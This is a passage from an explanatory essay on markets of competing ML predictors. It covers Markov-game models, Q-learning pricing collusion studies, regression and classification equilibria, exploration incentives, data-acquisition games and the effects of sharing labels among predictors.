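At α = 2, s is 0.881. If A is right for 60% of users and B for 50%, A gets 54% of the labels. If B is right for 90% instead, A gets only 39%, even though A's accuracy is the same. Over 4,000 users, with accuracies held fixed, A gets about 600 fewer training examples against the more accurate B.

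Opponents in a Markov game can also affect what an agent learns. Littman worried that an uncooperative opponent could confine minimax-Q to a small part of the game. But the agent still receives a reward and a new state after each of its own actions. A stronger Pong opponent wins more points, but the other network still receives the screen and its own score.

### Writing the market as a Markov game

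The market can still be written as a Markov game if the game is partially observed. One way to do it is:

- The state consists of every predictor's dataset, plus the current user's features and label.
- Each predictor observes its own dataset and the user's features.
- Its action is a prediction for that user.
- The user then selects a predictor by the softmax rule. The example joins that predictor's dataset, and a new user arrives.
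- The selected predictor receives a reward of 1, and the others receive 0.

The state has to include the datasets because they affect what the predictors will guess next. If predictors discard their examples after each update, as in Su and Dean's model, the state includes the predictors' current parameters instead.

Alternatively, the action can be a training rule, such as nearest neighbors or a neural network with a certain retraining schedule. The rule then makes all the predictions. In the original simulations, every predictor uses the same fixed rule, so the players have no choice to make.

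Each user selects exactly one predictor, so the predictors' rewards for that user always sum to 1. Subtracting 1/k from each of the k predictors' rewards makes the game zero-sum. With two predictors, the selected one gets +1/2 and the other gets −1/2, so winning a user is like winning a point in Pong.

This game is too large to solve exactly. With four predictors and 4,000 users, there are 4⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, ways to divide the users' examples among the predictors, even for one fixed sequence of users. Shapley's method would need a value for each division, and it also assumes that the players can see the state.

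Even solving the game would tell us little about the questions that the market model was built to answer. Suppose two predictors start with equal amounts of seed data, have the same actions available, and compete for a fixed number of rounds. Swapping their names changes nothing, so the game must have the same value for both. In the zero-sum version, their values also add up to zero, so each is 0. In terms of the original rewards, each predictor can expect half the users.

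This is true whether the predictors are good or bad. The table compares the two specialists and the two identical predictors from the earlier example with a pair that is always right.

| Two predictors at α = 2 | Each predictor's share of users | Sum of their accuracies | Accuracy that users receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each right for 60% of users | 50% | 1.20 | 0.905 |
| Identical, each right for 70% | 50% | 1.40 | 0.70 |
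| Always right | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The game's rewards depend only on the first column of numbers, which never changes. Users' welfare is in the last column. A modeler could add the users as players who want correct predictions, but then the rewards would no longer sum to a constant.

The choice of reward is also questionable. Ginart and colleagues say predictors can be seen as agents trying to attract as many users as possible, while Kwon and colleagues define a predictor's utility as its accuracy over the whole population. This second definition makes the game general-sum, since both predictors can improve at once, as the third column shows.

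In both papers, the predictors fit the labels they have. Doing so need not maximize population accuracy or the number of users, so there is no reason to expect these training rules to reach an equilibrium.

The game form is more useful for measuring how vulnerable a company is to a better competitor. Suppose a company's training rule gives it an accuracy of 60%, and some rival could reach 90%. At α = 2, the company's share would be 39% instead of 50%, so the rule's exploitability is at least 0.11 users per round, ignoring the early rounds when both are still learning. At α = 0, the exploitability would be zero because users would choose at random.

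With three or more predictors, subtracting 1/k helps even less, because the theory of two-player zero-sum games no longer applies. The market also doesn't split into separate contests between pairs of players, as the games Park and colleagues studied do. At α = 2, a correct predictor facing two wrong rivals wins the user with probability 0.787. If one rival becomes correct, the probability falls by 0.319, to 0.468. If the other rival becomes correct too, it falls by only another 0.135. In separate contests, the loss caused by one rival becoming correct would not depend on whether the other was correct.

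### Pricing algorithms

Some markets can be modeled directly as Markov games. When companies use learning programs to set prices, each can usually see what its competitors charged, and each earns a profit or loss in every period.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that set prices using Q-learning. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, the action is the firm's next price, and the reward is its profit. With 15 possible prices per firm, there are 225 states, and each firm's program stores 3,375 Q-values, one for each combination of state and next price. Customers buy one of the products or nothing, following a softmax rule based on quality and price.

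Both firms update every period and optimize for profit, but the game is not zero-sum, because high prices can increase both firms' profits at their customers' expense. A modeler who assumed it was zero-sum because the two firms compete for customers would rule out collusion from the start.

The programs learned to charge high prices. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive outcome (the one-period Nash equilibrium) and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. Across a wide range of learning settings, average profits were between 70% and 90% on this scale. In the main experiment, they reached 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. The programs had no instructions to collude and could communicate only through their prices.

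Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the original cut unprofitable. The programs had learned a strategy that punishes price cuts and then resumes cooperation.

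With moderate settings, the programs' learning took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or nearly ten months if they changed prices every 30 seconds. Companies would therefore probably do much of the training against a simulated rival, which may not behave like the real one.

### What a program learns about prices it did not charge

Q-learning updates only the value of the price the firm charged. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) call this asynchronous learning and compare it with synchronous learning, in which the program also works out what every other price would have earned.

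In the paper's main example, two firms sell identical products that cost $2 each to make. Together they can sell one unit per period at any price up to $10. The cheaper firm makes the sale, and if prices are equal, each firm gets half. Suppose firm A charges $7 and firm B charges $8. An asynchronous program at firm A learns only that $7 earned a profit of $5. A synchronous program also calculates that $6 would have earned $4, that matching B at $8 would have earned $3, and that $9 would have earned nothing. This calculation requires B's price and information about how customers respond to prices.

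Asker and colleagues first considered programs that count only the current period's profit and store no past prices, so they cannot punish a price cut. The synchronous programs always reached a competitive price, which was $2.13 in the 100 runs of the main comparison. The asynchronous programs reached a median price of $8.34 and never went below $5.06.

The asynchronous programs get stuck because they stop testing prices that did badly in the past. Each program starts with an estimate of between $10 and $20 for every price, which is more than any price can earn. After each period, it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

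new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × profit

The program then charges the price with the highest estimate. Since every estimate starts too high, each price earns less than estimated, so the program tries many of them.

Both firms can settle on a price once half the market at that price is worth more than their estimates for all other prices. At $8.34, half the market is worth $3.17, and an estimate that starts at $15 falls below that after 15 periods without a sale. At $2.13, half the market is worth 6.5 cents, and the same estimate takes 52 such periods to fall below that. The firms are therefore likely to settle on a high price long before they learn to prefer a low one.

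Once both firms charge $8.34, either could nearly double its profit by charging slightly less and making the whole sale. But a firm's program never tries that lower price again if its estimate for that price fell below $3.17 earlier, when the rival was charging even less.

Asker and colleagues proved that this difference holds beyond their example. For programs that ignore future profits, synchronous learning can settle only on a Nash equilibrium of the single-period game. Asynchronous learning can settle on any price if the starting estimates vary enough.

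Random experiments only partly solve the problem. When the asynchronous programs were still choosing 40% of their prices at random after 10,000 periods, the median final price was $4.15, about twice the competitive level. Adding firms worked better. With three firms, 71.5% of runs ended above the competitive level, compared with 19.9% with four and almost none with ten.

Asker and colleagues also found that final prices fell sharply, to between $2.03 and $3.84, when they told the programs only that a higher price never increases sales. A program that sells nothing at $7 can then infer that it would have sold nothing at $8 or $9, and lower its estimates for those prices too. If it makes a sale at $7, it can infer that it would also have made one at $6. The programs did not need to know their rivals' prices.

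Programs that value future profits are harder to keep competitive. The last column below shows results for programs that remember the previous period's prices and use a discount factor of 0.95. The monopoly price is $10 in both columns, and competitive prices are about $2 to $2.50.

| What the program learns each period | Final price, ignoring the future | Median final price, valuing the future |
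|---|---|---|
| The profit from the price it charged | Median $8.34 | $10.00 |
| Also that higher prices never increase sales | $2.03 to $3.84 | $7.50 |
| The profit every price would have earned | $2.13 | $6.25 |

Better feedback lowers prices in both columns, but it does not make far-sighted programs competitive. A synchronous program can calculate what a price cut would have earned today, but not how its rival would have responded tomorrow, because the cut never happened. Its estimate of that response may be too pessimistic, or the rival may really have learned to punish price cuts.

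Calvano and colleagues conclude that the high prices in their main experiment depend on punishment, because profits fell close to the competitive level when their programs had no memory or put little weight on the future. But Asker and colleagues' asynchronous programs charged high prices even when they could not punish anyone.

Differences in exploration probably explain much of this. Calvano and colleagues' programs began by choosing prices at random and explored for hundreds of thousands of periods, so they had many chances to discover that undercutting pays. Asker and colleagues' main programs never experimented once their optimistic starting estimates had worn off. The products also differ, which matters because a firm selling an identical product loses every customer when its rival undercuts it. High prices in a simulation can come from collusion or from poor learning, and checking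 whether each program is making its best reply to the other helps to distinguish the two. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, both programs made their best reply in about half of the runs.

In a predictor market, when a selected predictor receives a label, the label shows whether any other guess would have been correct, so feedback about accuracy is synchronous. The label doesn't show whether another guess would have won the user, because that also depends on rivals' guesses. An unselected predictor gets no label to learn from, whereas a firm that makes no sale still learns that its price earned nothing.

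### Three competitions to classify

Park and colleagues mention security games in which each attack on a target raises its level of protection, so later attacks are less likely to succeed. Protection levels are a natural choice of state, and the attacker and defender both act and learn in every round. If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, this is a zero-sum Markov game, and the defender should want a policy with low exploitability. If attacks cost the attacker money that the defender does not receive, the game is general-sum, and the defender can use a safe policy, though it may be too cautious.

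Two competing search engines form a market with user selection, because each predicts which links a user wants and only the engine she uses sees what she clicks. An engine also does not see searches typed into its rival, but this does not affect the basic simulation, where unselected predictors discard the features anyway. The feedback does need to change, because a click does not reveal a better link that the engine failed to show. The simulation should also use returning users, since people search repeatedly.

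In Kwon and colleagues' car insurance example, companies compete to predict which plan a driver would prefer. Some insurers also offer cheaper policies to drivers who let them monitor how they drive. A study of how customers' choices bias the insurers' models can reasonably hold prices fixed, as Kwon and colleagues do, and simulate the market. A general-sum pricing game is the better choice for studying whether automated pricing raises premiums.

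Neither model is enough if insurers use prices to get data. A company with few records of new drivers in their thirties might offer them a discount, lose money on them this year, and predict their claims better next year. To model that decision, the game's state must include the insurers' datasets and recent premiums, and the reward must be profit. This makes it a partially observed general-sum Markov game in which only the chosen insurer gets the driver's data. The game is too large to solve exactly, so the modeler would have to simulate it with specific learning rules and check whether other rules change the results.

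## When predictors are designed to win users

In the original market simulations, predictors fit the labels they receive, and any specialization is unplanned. A company could instead choose its model to attract as many users as possible. Its best choice then depends on what its rivals offer, so the market becomes a game.

### The game between firms

To define such a game, a modeler specifies:

- each firm's strategies, such as the set of predictors it can choose from
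- the rule by which users select a firm
- each firm's payoff, usually its expected share of users

In a pure Nash equilibrium, each firm picks one predictor, and no firm can gain users by switching while the others keep theirs. If firms choose only once, the game is closer to a matrix game with a very large payoff table than to a Markov game. The game is constant-sum if every user picks exactly one firm.

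A firm competing for users should sometimes just maximize its accuracy, as it would without a rival. With two firms, right-or-wrong predictions and the softmax rule, a firm's share of users at a given α depends only on the gap between the two firms' accuracies over the whole population. The firm cannot change its rival's accuracy, so it wins the most users by being as accurate as possible. Maximizing accuracy may not win the most users when predictions are numbers, when there are three or more firms, or when users favor one firm for other reasons.

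A firm that sees only its own users' labels cannot directly measure its accuracy over the whole population. Many equilibrium models avoid this problem by assuming that firms have labels from the whole population.

| What a firm chooses | How users choose | Labels the firm sees |
|---|---|---|
| A regression line to beat one fixed rival | The closer prediction | All labels in a random sample, plus the rival's errors |
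| A regression line, when rivals also respond | Any prediction that is close enough | All labels in a shared random sample |
| A classifier | Usually a correct prediction | All, since firms know the whole population |
| A way of exploring | The firm with the higher expected reward | Only its own users' outcomes |
| Whether to buy data | Mostly the firm with the lower average error | All labels in the random samples it owns |
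| Nothing, as it just retrains | A gradual shift to the more accurate firm | Only its own users' labels |

### Beating a known rival

Suppose five apartments have identical features. Four sell for $100,000 and one sells for $200,000. A firm that uses least squares predicts the mean, $120,000, for all five. A rival that predicts $119,000 is closer to the sale price for four of them, and its mean squared error is less than 0.1% higher.

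Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, in *Best Response Regression* (2017), show how to find the line that beats a given opponent most often. The firm has a random sample of past sales, with each sale price and the size of the opponent's error. For each sale, a candidate line can beat the opponent, be too high, or be too low. The algorithm works as follows:

1. List which of these three results some line can achieve on the first sale.
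2. Add the other sales one at a time. Extend every pattern of results in all three ways, and use linear programming to discard patterns that no line can produce.
3. Pick the pattern with the most wins and a line that produces it.

With 100 sales there are 3¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, but a line with one feature can produce at most 20,001 of them. Each sale adds two parallel boundaries to the plane of possible slopes and intercepts, and the resulting 200 boundaries divide the plane into at most that many regions. This maximum grows quickly as features are added, and the problem is NP-hard when the number of features is not fixed.

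In a test on 506 records of Boston house prices with 14 features, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz gave a general-purpose solver one minute to find a line that would win many users. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the line's predictions were closer than those of least squares on an average of 64% of unseen records. It did equally well when the least-squares opponent had also trained on those records. The line won most users while having about the same mean squared error on unseen records as its opponent.

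An opponent that minimized absolute errors was harder to beat, losing on 57% of unseen records. In the apartment example, this opponent would predict the median, $100,000. No other predictor could be closer for the four cheaper apartments.

The method requires labels for users who chose the rival. These labels are available for house sales, where prices are often public, but not for restaurant visits. The method also assumes that the rival does not respond.

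### When every firm responds

*Regression Equilibrium* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2019) lets all the firms choose their predictors strategically. Each user has a tolerance, such as $10,000, and accepts any prediction within that distance of the true value. She visits the firms in random order and stays with the first whose prediction is close enough. If n firms are close enough, each wins her with probability 1/n. The payoffs do not sum to a constant, because no firm wins her when every prediction is too far off.

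This game always has a pure equilibrium on a finite sample of users. To see why, give each user a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, where n is the number of firms that are accurate for her, and average the scores over all users. When a firm becomes accurate for a user whom two others already serve, its payoff from her rises by 1/3, and so does her score. When one firm changes its predictor, the average score therefore changes by the same amount as that firm's payoff.

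Each time a firm switches to a better predictor, the average score rises. With four firms, this score cannot exceed 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. If firms switch only when they gain at least 0.01, they stop after at most 208 switches. Matching pennies has no such score, so independent learners can cycle forever.

All the firms see the same labeled random sample. If their models are not too flexible and the sample is large enough, an approximate equilibrium on the sample is probably also one for the whole population. This can fail when models are very flexible. In one example, a firm predicts 0 for every user in the sample but predicts correctly for everyone else. Each of its two rivals must predict a single label for all users. In the sample, users with label 1 are poorly served, so both rivals predict 1. Each wins a sixth of the population, but either would win a quarter by switching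 to 0.

The game can also have no equilibrium if users always choose the closest prediction. Suppose users' features are spread evenly from 0 to 3. Labels lie between 1 and 2 in the outer thirds of this range, and between 0 and 1 in the middle third. Whichever straight lines two firms use to predict the labels, one of them can switch to another line and win almost two-thirds of the users. Randomizing might produce an equilibrium, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, but Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz leave that question open.

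*A Market for Accuracy* gives a more reassuring result for markets with two firms. At any equilibrium, neither firm can hold more than two-thirds of the market. If both firms can use the same models, the smaller one can always copy its rival's predictor and win at least half as many users as the rival has now, so it would gain by switching if it had fewer than that. If both firms begin with the same classifier, each ends up with at least as many users as before, and users are at least as well off.

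Competing learners often gain by specializing differently, but two can share a specialty in equilibrium. Suppose there are three learners and two equally common conditions, and learners with the same specialty split its reward equally. If two learners specialize in one condition and the third in the other, neither of the two gains by moving, because the other specialty would then be just as crowded. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* argues instead that when learners outnumber the conditions they can specialize in, two with identical specialties cannot be in equilibrium because one would move to a less crowded specialty.

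### How better features can make users worse off

In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) studied competing firms that all have the same information about each user. They found that improving this information can make the firms' predictions more alike and leave users with more errors.

In their example, 60% of users have label 1 and 40% have label 0. Three firms compete, and users always choose a correct firm if there is one. At first the firms know nothing about individual users, so each must predict the same label for everyone. If all three predict 1, each gets a third of the market. A firm that switches to 0 gets the 40% of users with that label. At equilibrium, two firms predict 1 and one predicts 0, so every user can find a correct prediction.

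Now suppose the firms learn a feature that splits users into two equal groups. In group A, 60% of users have label 0, and in group B, 80% have label 1. The best single predictor is now right 70% of the time instead of 60%. In group A, the firms still predict both labels between them. But in group B, a firm that alone predicted 0 would win only 20% of the users, less than the third it gets by predicting 1. All three firms therefore predict 1 there and are wrong for 20% of the group, or 10% of all users.

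The result depends on how well users choose. Jagadeesan and colleagues' choice rule is softmax with a noise level c, which equals 1/α when predictions are either right or wrong. Solving the same example at other values of α gives:

| | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best single predictor | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy users receive, α = 1 | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy users receive, α = 2 | 88% | 84% |
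| Accuracy users receive, perfect choice | 100% | 90% |

When α is below ln 4 (about 1.39), too few users would find the firm that predicts the less common label, so no firm predicts it. Better features then help users, but above that value the new feature makes users worse off. A modeler therefore needs an estimate of α before applying this result to a real market.

For any number of firms m, perfect choice and two labels, some firm will predict the less common label in a group if more than 1/m of the group has it. Otherwise all the firms predict the more common label. If r(x) is the share of users with features x who have the less common label, the share of all users who get a wrong prediction is

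E[ r(x), counted only where r(x) < 1/m ]

Suppose there are three firms and all users look alike. If r is 0.34, nobody gets a wrong prediction. If better features lower r to 0.32, 32% of users get a wrong prediction. Lowering r further reduces that share, which reaches zero at r = 0. With ten firms, the jump happens at r = 0.1, so at most about 10% of users get a wrong prediction.

With two equally popular firms, the jump would be at r = 1/2, the highest r can be, so better features never hurt. This fits the earlier point that each of two such firms maximizes its accuracy.

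The effect returns when one firm is more popular than the other. Suppose 70% of users choose the larger of two firms when both are right or both are wrong. The larger firm gains by making the same prediction as its rival, and the smaller one gains by differing, much as in matching pennies. If r is 0.4, both firms randomize, and 19% of users get a wrong prediction. If r falls to 0.29, the smaller firm no longer gains by differing, so both firms predict the more common label and 29% of users get a wrong prediction.

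Jagadeesan and colleagues also tested the effect on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, using features from five image-recognition networks. Competing firms trained simple classifiers on these features and took turns adjusting them to win more users. A single firm made fewer errors with ResNet50's features than with AlexNet's. Users also did better with ResNet50 when three or four firms competed, but they did better with AlexNet when there were five or eight. In a version with ten classes, VGG16's features were better than ResNet18's for a single firm, but users did better with ResNet18's at every number of competing firms tested.

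In both the theory and the tests, firms know the labels of the whole population. A firm that knew only its own users' labels might not discover that a group of users is badly served, and so might not switch to serving them.

### Competition can discourage exploration

Aridor and colleagues studied two firms that learn only from the users who choose them. Each firm repeatedly picks among a few actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the action it picked (bandit feedback). A greedy algorithm always takes the action that currently looks best, while an exploring algorithm sometimes tries others to learn about them.

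Each firm commits to an algorithm in advance to try to win the most users. In the theoretical version, users know both algorithms and how many users came before them, but not what happened to those users. They choose the firm with the higher expected reward.

For example, suppose two restaurant services can recommend an old restaurant that pleases 60% of diners or a new one. The new one is equally likely to please 90% or 10%, so its expected rate is 50%. A greedy service recommends the old restaurant. An exploring service plans to recommend the new one to its first 20 users and then keep whichever is better. The first diner prefers a 60% chance to a 50% chance, so she chooses the greedy service. The exploring service therefore learns nothing about the new restaurant, and every later diner makes the same choice.

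Yet exploration would have helped later diners. After the trial, a service would recommend a 90% restaurant half the time and the 60% one otherwise, averaging 75%. Aridor and colleagues prove that when users always choose the firm with the higher expected reward, the greedy algorithm is each firm's best choice, whatever the other does.

Suppose instead that 10% of diners pick a service at random. The exploring service then gets 5% of diners, so it finishes its trial after about 400 arrivals. From then on, its expected rate is 75%, and everyone who doesn't choose at random prefers it. Aridor and colleagues prove that a sufficiently better algorithm wins this way after an initial period.

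A rival can still beat any given algorithm by mixing some greedy steps into it. The mixture learns more slowly, but it can offer slightly better service at each moment, which is enough to win every user who is not choosing at random. As a result, the game usually has no pure equilibrium.

Exploration is most attractive at moderate levels of competition. If all users choose at random, a better algorithm wins no extra users, and if they all choose whichever firm is currently best, a firm that explores risks losing them. Aridor and colleagues relate this to an older idea in economics that innovation is highest when competition is moderate.

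The greedy algorithm also often won in simulations where firms had public reputation scores, but not always. Letting one firm enter early encouraged it to explore, because it could learn before it had a competitor. The later entrant often did best with the greedy algorithm. Users were better off than when both firms entered together, but even a small head start in data could grow into a large difference in market share. A policy that protects new entrants could therefore reduce the incentive to explore.

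### Buying data before competing

*Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (Dong, Elzayn and colleagues, 2019) studies two firms that can each try to buy the same extra dataset. Only one can have it, and if both want it, a coin toss decides which firm gets it. All the data are random labeled samples from the population, so the firms see labels regardless of which users they serve. After the sale, each firm trains the best model it can.

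Users leave a firm after a certain number of mistakes in a row, a. If the firms' error rates are e₁ and e₂, the first firm's market share is

e₂ᵃ / (e₁ᵃ + e₂ᵃ)

Suppose the stronger firm has 2,000 examples, the weaker one has 1,000, and another 1,000 are for sale. Error is 10% with 1,000 examples and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If a = 2, each firm's market share is proportional to its number of examples.

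| Who gets the data | Stronger firm's share | Average error users experience |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.7% | 8.0% |
| The stronger firm | 75.0% | 6.8% |
| The weaker firm | 50.0% | 7.1% |

Suppose the data costs 15% of the market's value. At the only equilibrium, both firms try to buy it, and each gets it and pays for it half the time. After costs, the stronger firm expects 55% of the market's value and the weaker one 30%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would do better if neither bought the data (66.7% and 33.3%), but if only one firm stopped trying to buy it, the other would be certain to get it.

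If the data cost between 16.7% and 25%, the firms may both try to buy, both stay out, or randomize. Above 25%, both stay out. The stronger firm's expected share does not rise in any of these equilibria, and it falls from 66.7% to 62.5% if both try to buy. Dong and colleagues prove that the game tends away from monopoly and call its effect "antimonopolistic", whereas Ginart and colleagues describe it as tending toward monopoly.

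Dong and colleagues also conclude that users would prefer the stronger firm to get the data, and their theorem states this for every a. It holds in the table because many users benefit when the more popular firm improves. But it fails if users leave after one mistake instead of two. Their average error is then 7.3% when the stronger firm gets the data and 7.1% when the weaker one does. Users who leave sooner spend more time with the weaker firm, so improving it matters more.

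Ginart and colleagues mainly object that this approach treats learning algorithms as black boxes. It assumes that a firm's error depends only on how much data the firm has, not on which users the data came from or how the firm's algorithm uses it. In the earlier lock-in example, a nearest-neighbor predictor collected thousands of examples with the same label and stayed at 50% accuracy. Under Dong and colleagues' formula, its error would be close to zero.

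The objection does not undermine Dong and colleagues' result, which concerns a single purchase of random data, where no such bias exists. But it matters when firms get data from their users, because a larger firm would then keep collecting more examples, which could reverse the narrowing of the gap. Dong and colleagues leave this kind of feedback for future work.

### When users and models adapt in turn

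A market can settle into a stable pattern even if firms don't plan to win users. In a model by Dean and colleagues, for example, groups of users gradually shift their time between services. Each service retrains on its current users, sees only their labels, and does not try to attract anyone else.

Let β_i be the size of group i, w_ij the share of its time it spends on service j, and R_i(θ_j) its average error with that service's current model θ_j. The total error users experience is

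Σ_i Σ_j β_i·w_ij·R_i(θ_j)

Dean and colleagues prove that this total never rises, whether users move or services retrain. When users move, the models stay fixed and no group's average error increases. When services retrain, the groups stay where they are and no service's average error on its users increases. An individual group's error can still rise when its service retrains, for example if other users have joined and pull the model away from that group.

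The k-means algorithm for sorting data into clusters works the same way. It alternates between assigning each point to the nearest center and moving each center to the middle of its points. Like k-means, the market can settle on a poor arrangement.

Suppose there are two services and three groups of users. The groups contain 45%, 45% and 10% of users, and their best predictions are 0, 1 and 5, respectively. Error is the squared distance from a group's best prediction.

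| Arrangement | First service predicts | Second service predicts | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two groups together | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Last two groups together | 0.00 | 1.73 | 1.31 |

Both arrangements are stable, although the second has almost six times the total error. The middle group prefers a prediction of 1.73 to one of 0, so it stays. The small group has an average error of 10.7, but its only alternative is worse. Finding the best arrangement is NP-hard in general, so we cannot expect simple retraining to reach it every time.

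A group can also divide its time between services at a stable outcome, but only if those services are equally good for it and no model could serve it better. A tiny change in users' tastes can end this split. In a simulation with census data, six racial groups began with their time divided almost equally among three services that predicted commuting times, and each group ended up using only one service.

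Adding a service can lower total prediction error. Suppose one service splits into two identical copies that share its users equally. If some group was not getting its best possible predictions, a small disturbance makes the copies specialize, which lowers the total error. In Dean and colleagues' simulations, adding services reduced total error but left some groups worse off.

Dean and colleagues do not prove how quickly a market settles, and some markets never settle. For instance, if all groups want the same model, users may keep switching between equally good services. If users spend a fixed 20% of their time on one service out of habit, total error still never rises, but the results about which outcomes are stable no longer apply.

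The proofs also leave out sampling error, but Dean and colleagues found similar behavior in simulations where services estimated their average error from samples.

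## What changes when unselected predictors also receive labels

Under the selected-only rule, the market simulation adds each user's features and label only to the selected predictor's data. This rule is a modeling choice. A modeler could instead add them to every predictor's data without changing the users, the softmax rule or the learning algorithms.

When unselected predictors also receive labels, users' choices no longer affect what any predictor learns. Each predictor is an ordinary supervised learner trained on a random sample of the population.

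In the two-group lock-in example, A starts with one example from group 1 and B with one from group 2. Half of all users belong to group 2, so A now gets its first group-2 label after an average of 2 users, whatever α is. The first user supplies the label that one predictor lacks, and the other predictor gets its missing label after an average of 2 more users, so both reach 100% accuracy after an average of 3 users.

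| α | A's average wait, selected-only labels | A's average wait, shared labels | Wrong predictions users receive, selected-only | Wrong predictions users receive, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 users | 2 users | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 users | 2 users | 2 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 5,964 users | 2 users | 2 | 0.0007 |
| No mistakes | Forever | 2 users | 0 | 0 |

With shared labels, a predictor learns from a user even if she selects the rival, so it no longer depends on users selecting it by mistake.

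Sharing labels also gives each predictor more data. With 4 predictors and 4,000 users, each gets 4,000 new examples instead of about 1,000. A modeler can measure how much of an improvement comes from removing the bias by adding Ginart and colleagues' baseline, which removes only the bias.

### What informed users lose

Sharing labels doesn't hurt users in the lock-in example because one model can serve everyone, but it can hurt them a lot when no single model can. In the earlier example with noisy labels, 70% of users have label 1. Without sharing, one predictor can keep predicting 0 while the other predicts 1. With sharing, a predictor that starts with one more 0 than 1 has more 1s than 0s after about 5 users on average, and both predictors end up predicting 1.

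| | One predicts 0, the other 1 | Both predict 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Quality of experience, α = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Quality of experience, α = 2 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Sharing labels corrects the stuck predictor, but at α = 2 it makes users worse off, because the "mistake" was serving the 30% with label 0. As before, let s be the probability that a user picks the correct predictor when only one is correct. The stuck predictor's data support its guess only when s is above 0.7, which requires α above about 0.85. Users get correct predictions with probability s when the predictors disagree, compared with 0.7 when they agree. In this example, the mistake therefore sustains itself only when it makes users better off.

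The loss can be larger in regression. In the earlier example with evenly spread labels and perfectly informed users, two predictors settle at 0.25 and 0.75. With shared labels, both settle at 0.5, which lowers their average error over the population but quadruples the error of the predictions users select.

If one model trained on everyone's data is right 95% of the time, a market of identical copies gives users 95% accuracy, so sharing can lower their accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Companies can also keep some variety by using different features or learning algorithms.

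### Platforms with shared and separate data

Many platforms get no labels to share. They learn only how much a user liked the option they recommended, so somebody has to try the unfamiliar ones. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, compare shared and separate data in this setting. Their model works as follows:

1. Two platforms each commit to a bandit algorithm, which decides what to recommend given the data so far.
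2. Each of N users picks one platform and stays with it.
3. At every step, each platform recommends an option to each of its users, who receives a noisy reward. All users have the same tastes.
4. With separate data stores, a platform learns only from its own users. With a shared store, both platforms learn from everyone.

Users want the highest total reward, and platforms want as many users as possible. The same two algorithms can lead to several equilibria among users, so each platform judges an algorithm by the fewest users it might attract.

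Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the results with two benchmarks. The lower is the most a user could get from a platform with no other users, and the upper is the most each user could get if all N used the same platform.

They prove that when platforms keep their data separate, every result between the two benchmarks is possible at some equilibrium and nothing lower is, if the algorithms meet mild conditions on how they use data. Suppose the benchmarks are 60 and 80 points. An established platform has all the users but a weak algorithm, so it gives each of them 65. A rival enters with the best algorithm, but it can offer the first person who switches only 60 because it would have only that person's data. Nobody moves, although everyone would get 80 if they all moved together. The first platform could let its service fall to 60 without losing anyone.

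Sharing data removes this advantage but creates a different problem, because users benefit from experiments that other people undergo. Suppose an old restaurant is worth 6 points to every diner. A new one is worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability, and a single visit by anyone reveals which. Each of 100 diners eats out twice. For the first meal, platforms choose the probability of sending a diner to the new restaurant. For the second, they send everyone to the restaurant that looks better.

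A diner who tries the new restaurant loses 1 point on average. If anyone tries it, every diner can expect an extra 1.5 points on the second visit.

| Probability of sending each diner to the new restaurant | Chance that anyone tries it | Each diner's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.00 |
| 0.4% (equilibrium with shared data) | 34% | 12.50 |
| 4.9% (best for diners as a group) | 99% | 13.44 |

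If both platforms used 4.9%, one could do better by never sending its own diners to the new restaurant. A diner who switched to that platform would expect 13.49 points, because the other 99 would almost certainly do the experimenting. The platforms therefore cut back until a diner no longer gains from avoiding the experiment, which happens at 0.4%. Diners then get 12.5 points, no more than a lone diner would. With separate data, diners could get anywhere from 12.5 to 13.44 points.

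Jagadeesan and colleagues study a similar choice between a safe option and a risky one, but each trial gives only noisy information. In their version without discounting, the only symmetric equilibrium with shared data is strictly better for users than the worst equilibrium with separate data and strictly worse than the best one. Sharing therefore helps if the market would otherwise settle at a bad equilibrium, which they expect when one platform enters first. They conclude that steering a market with separate data toward its best equilibrium would serve users better than sharing, but they do not design a policy to do so.

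The users in this model have identical tastes, so sharing cannot deprive them of any useful specialization. In a market where tastes differ and platforms see only clicks, sharing could reduce both variety and experimentation.

### Partial remedies

A company that cannot get its rivals' labels can correct its data in four other ways, described below. Only buying labels has direct support from market simulations.

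More seed data makes a bad start less likely. In the noisy-label example, a predictor begins with more 0s than 1s 22% of the time with 3 seed labels, 8% with 11, and under 2% with 25. But later data can outweigh the seed sample. In the regression example, a predictor with 100 seed labels averaging 0.5 and 900 users' labels averaging 0.25 predicts 0.275. Ginart and colleagues fixed the seed size for each dataset, so their experiments do not show how much a larger sample would help.

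Ginart and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving unselected predictors users' features without their labels. In the lock-in example, the features alone would show A that a second group exists, but not what label it has. A could learn more by also recording which users it lost. At α = 2, it wins 88% of group 1 but only 12% of group 2, which is enough to infer group 2's label if there are only two possible labels. With ten, A could rule out only one.

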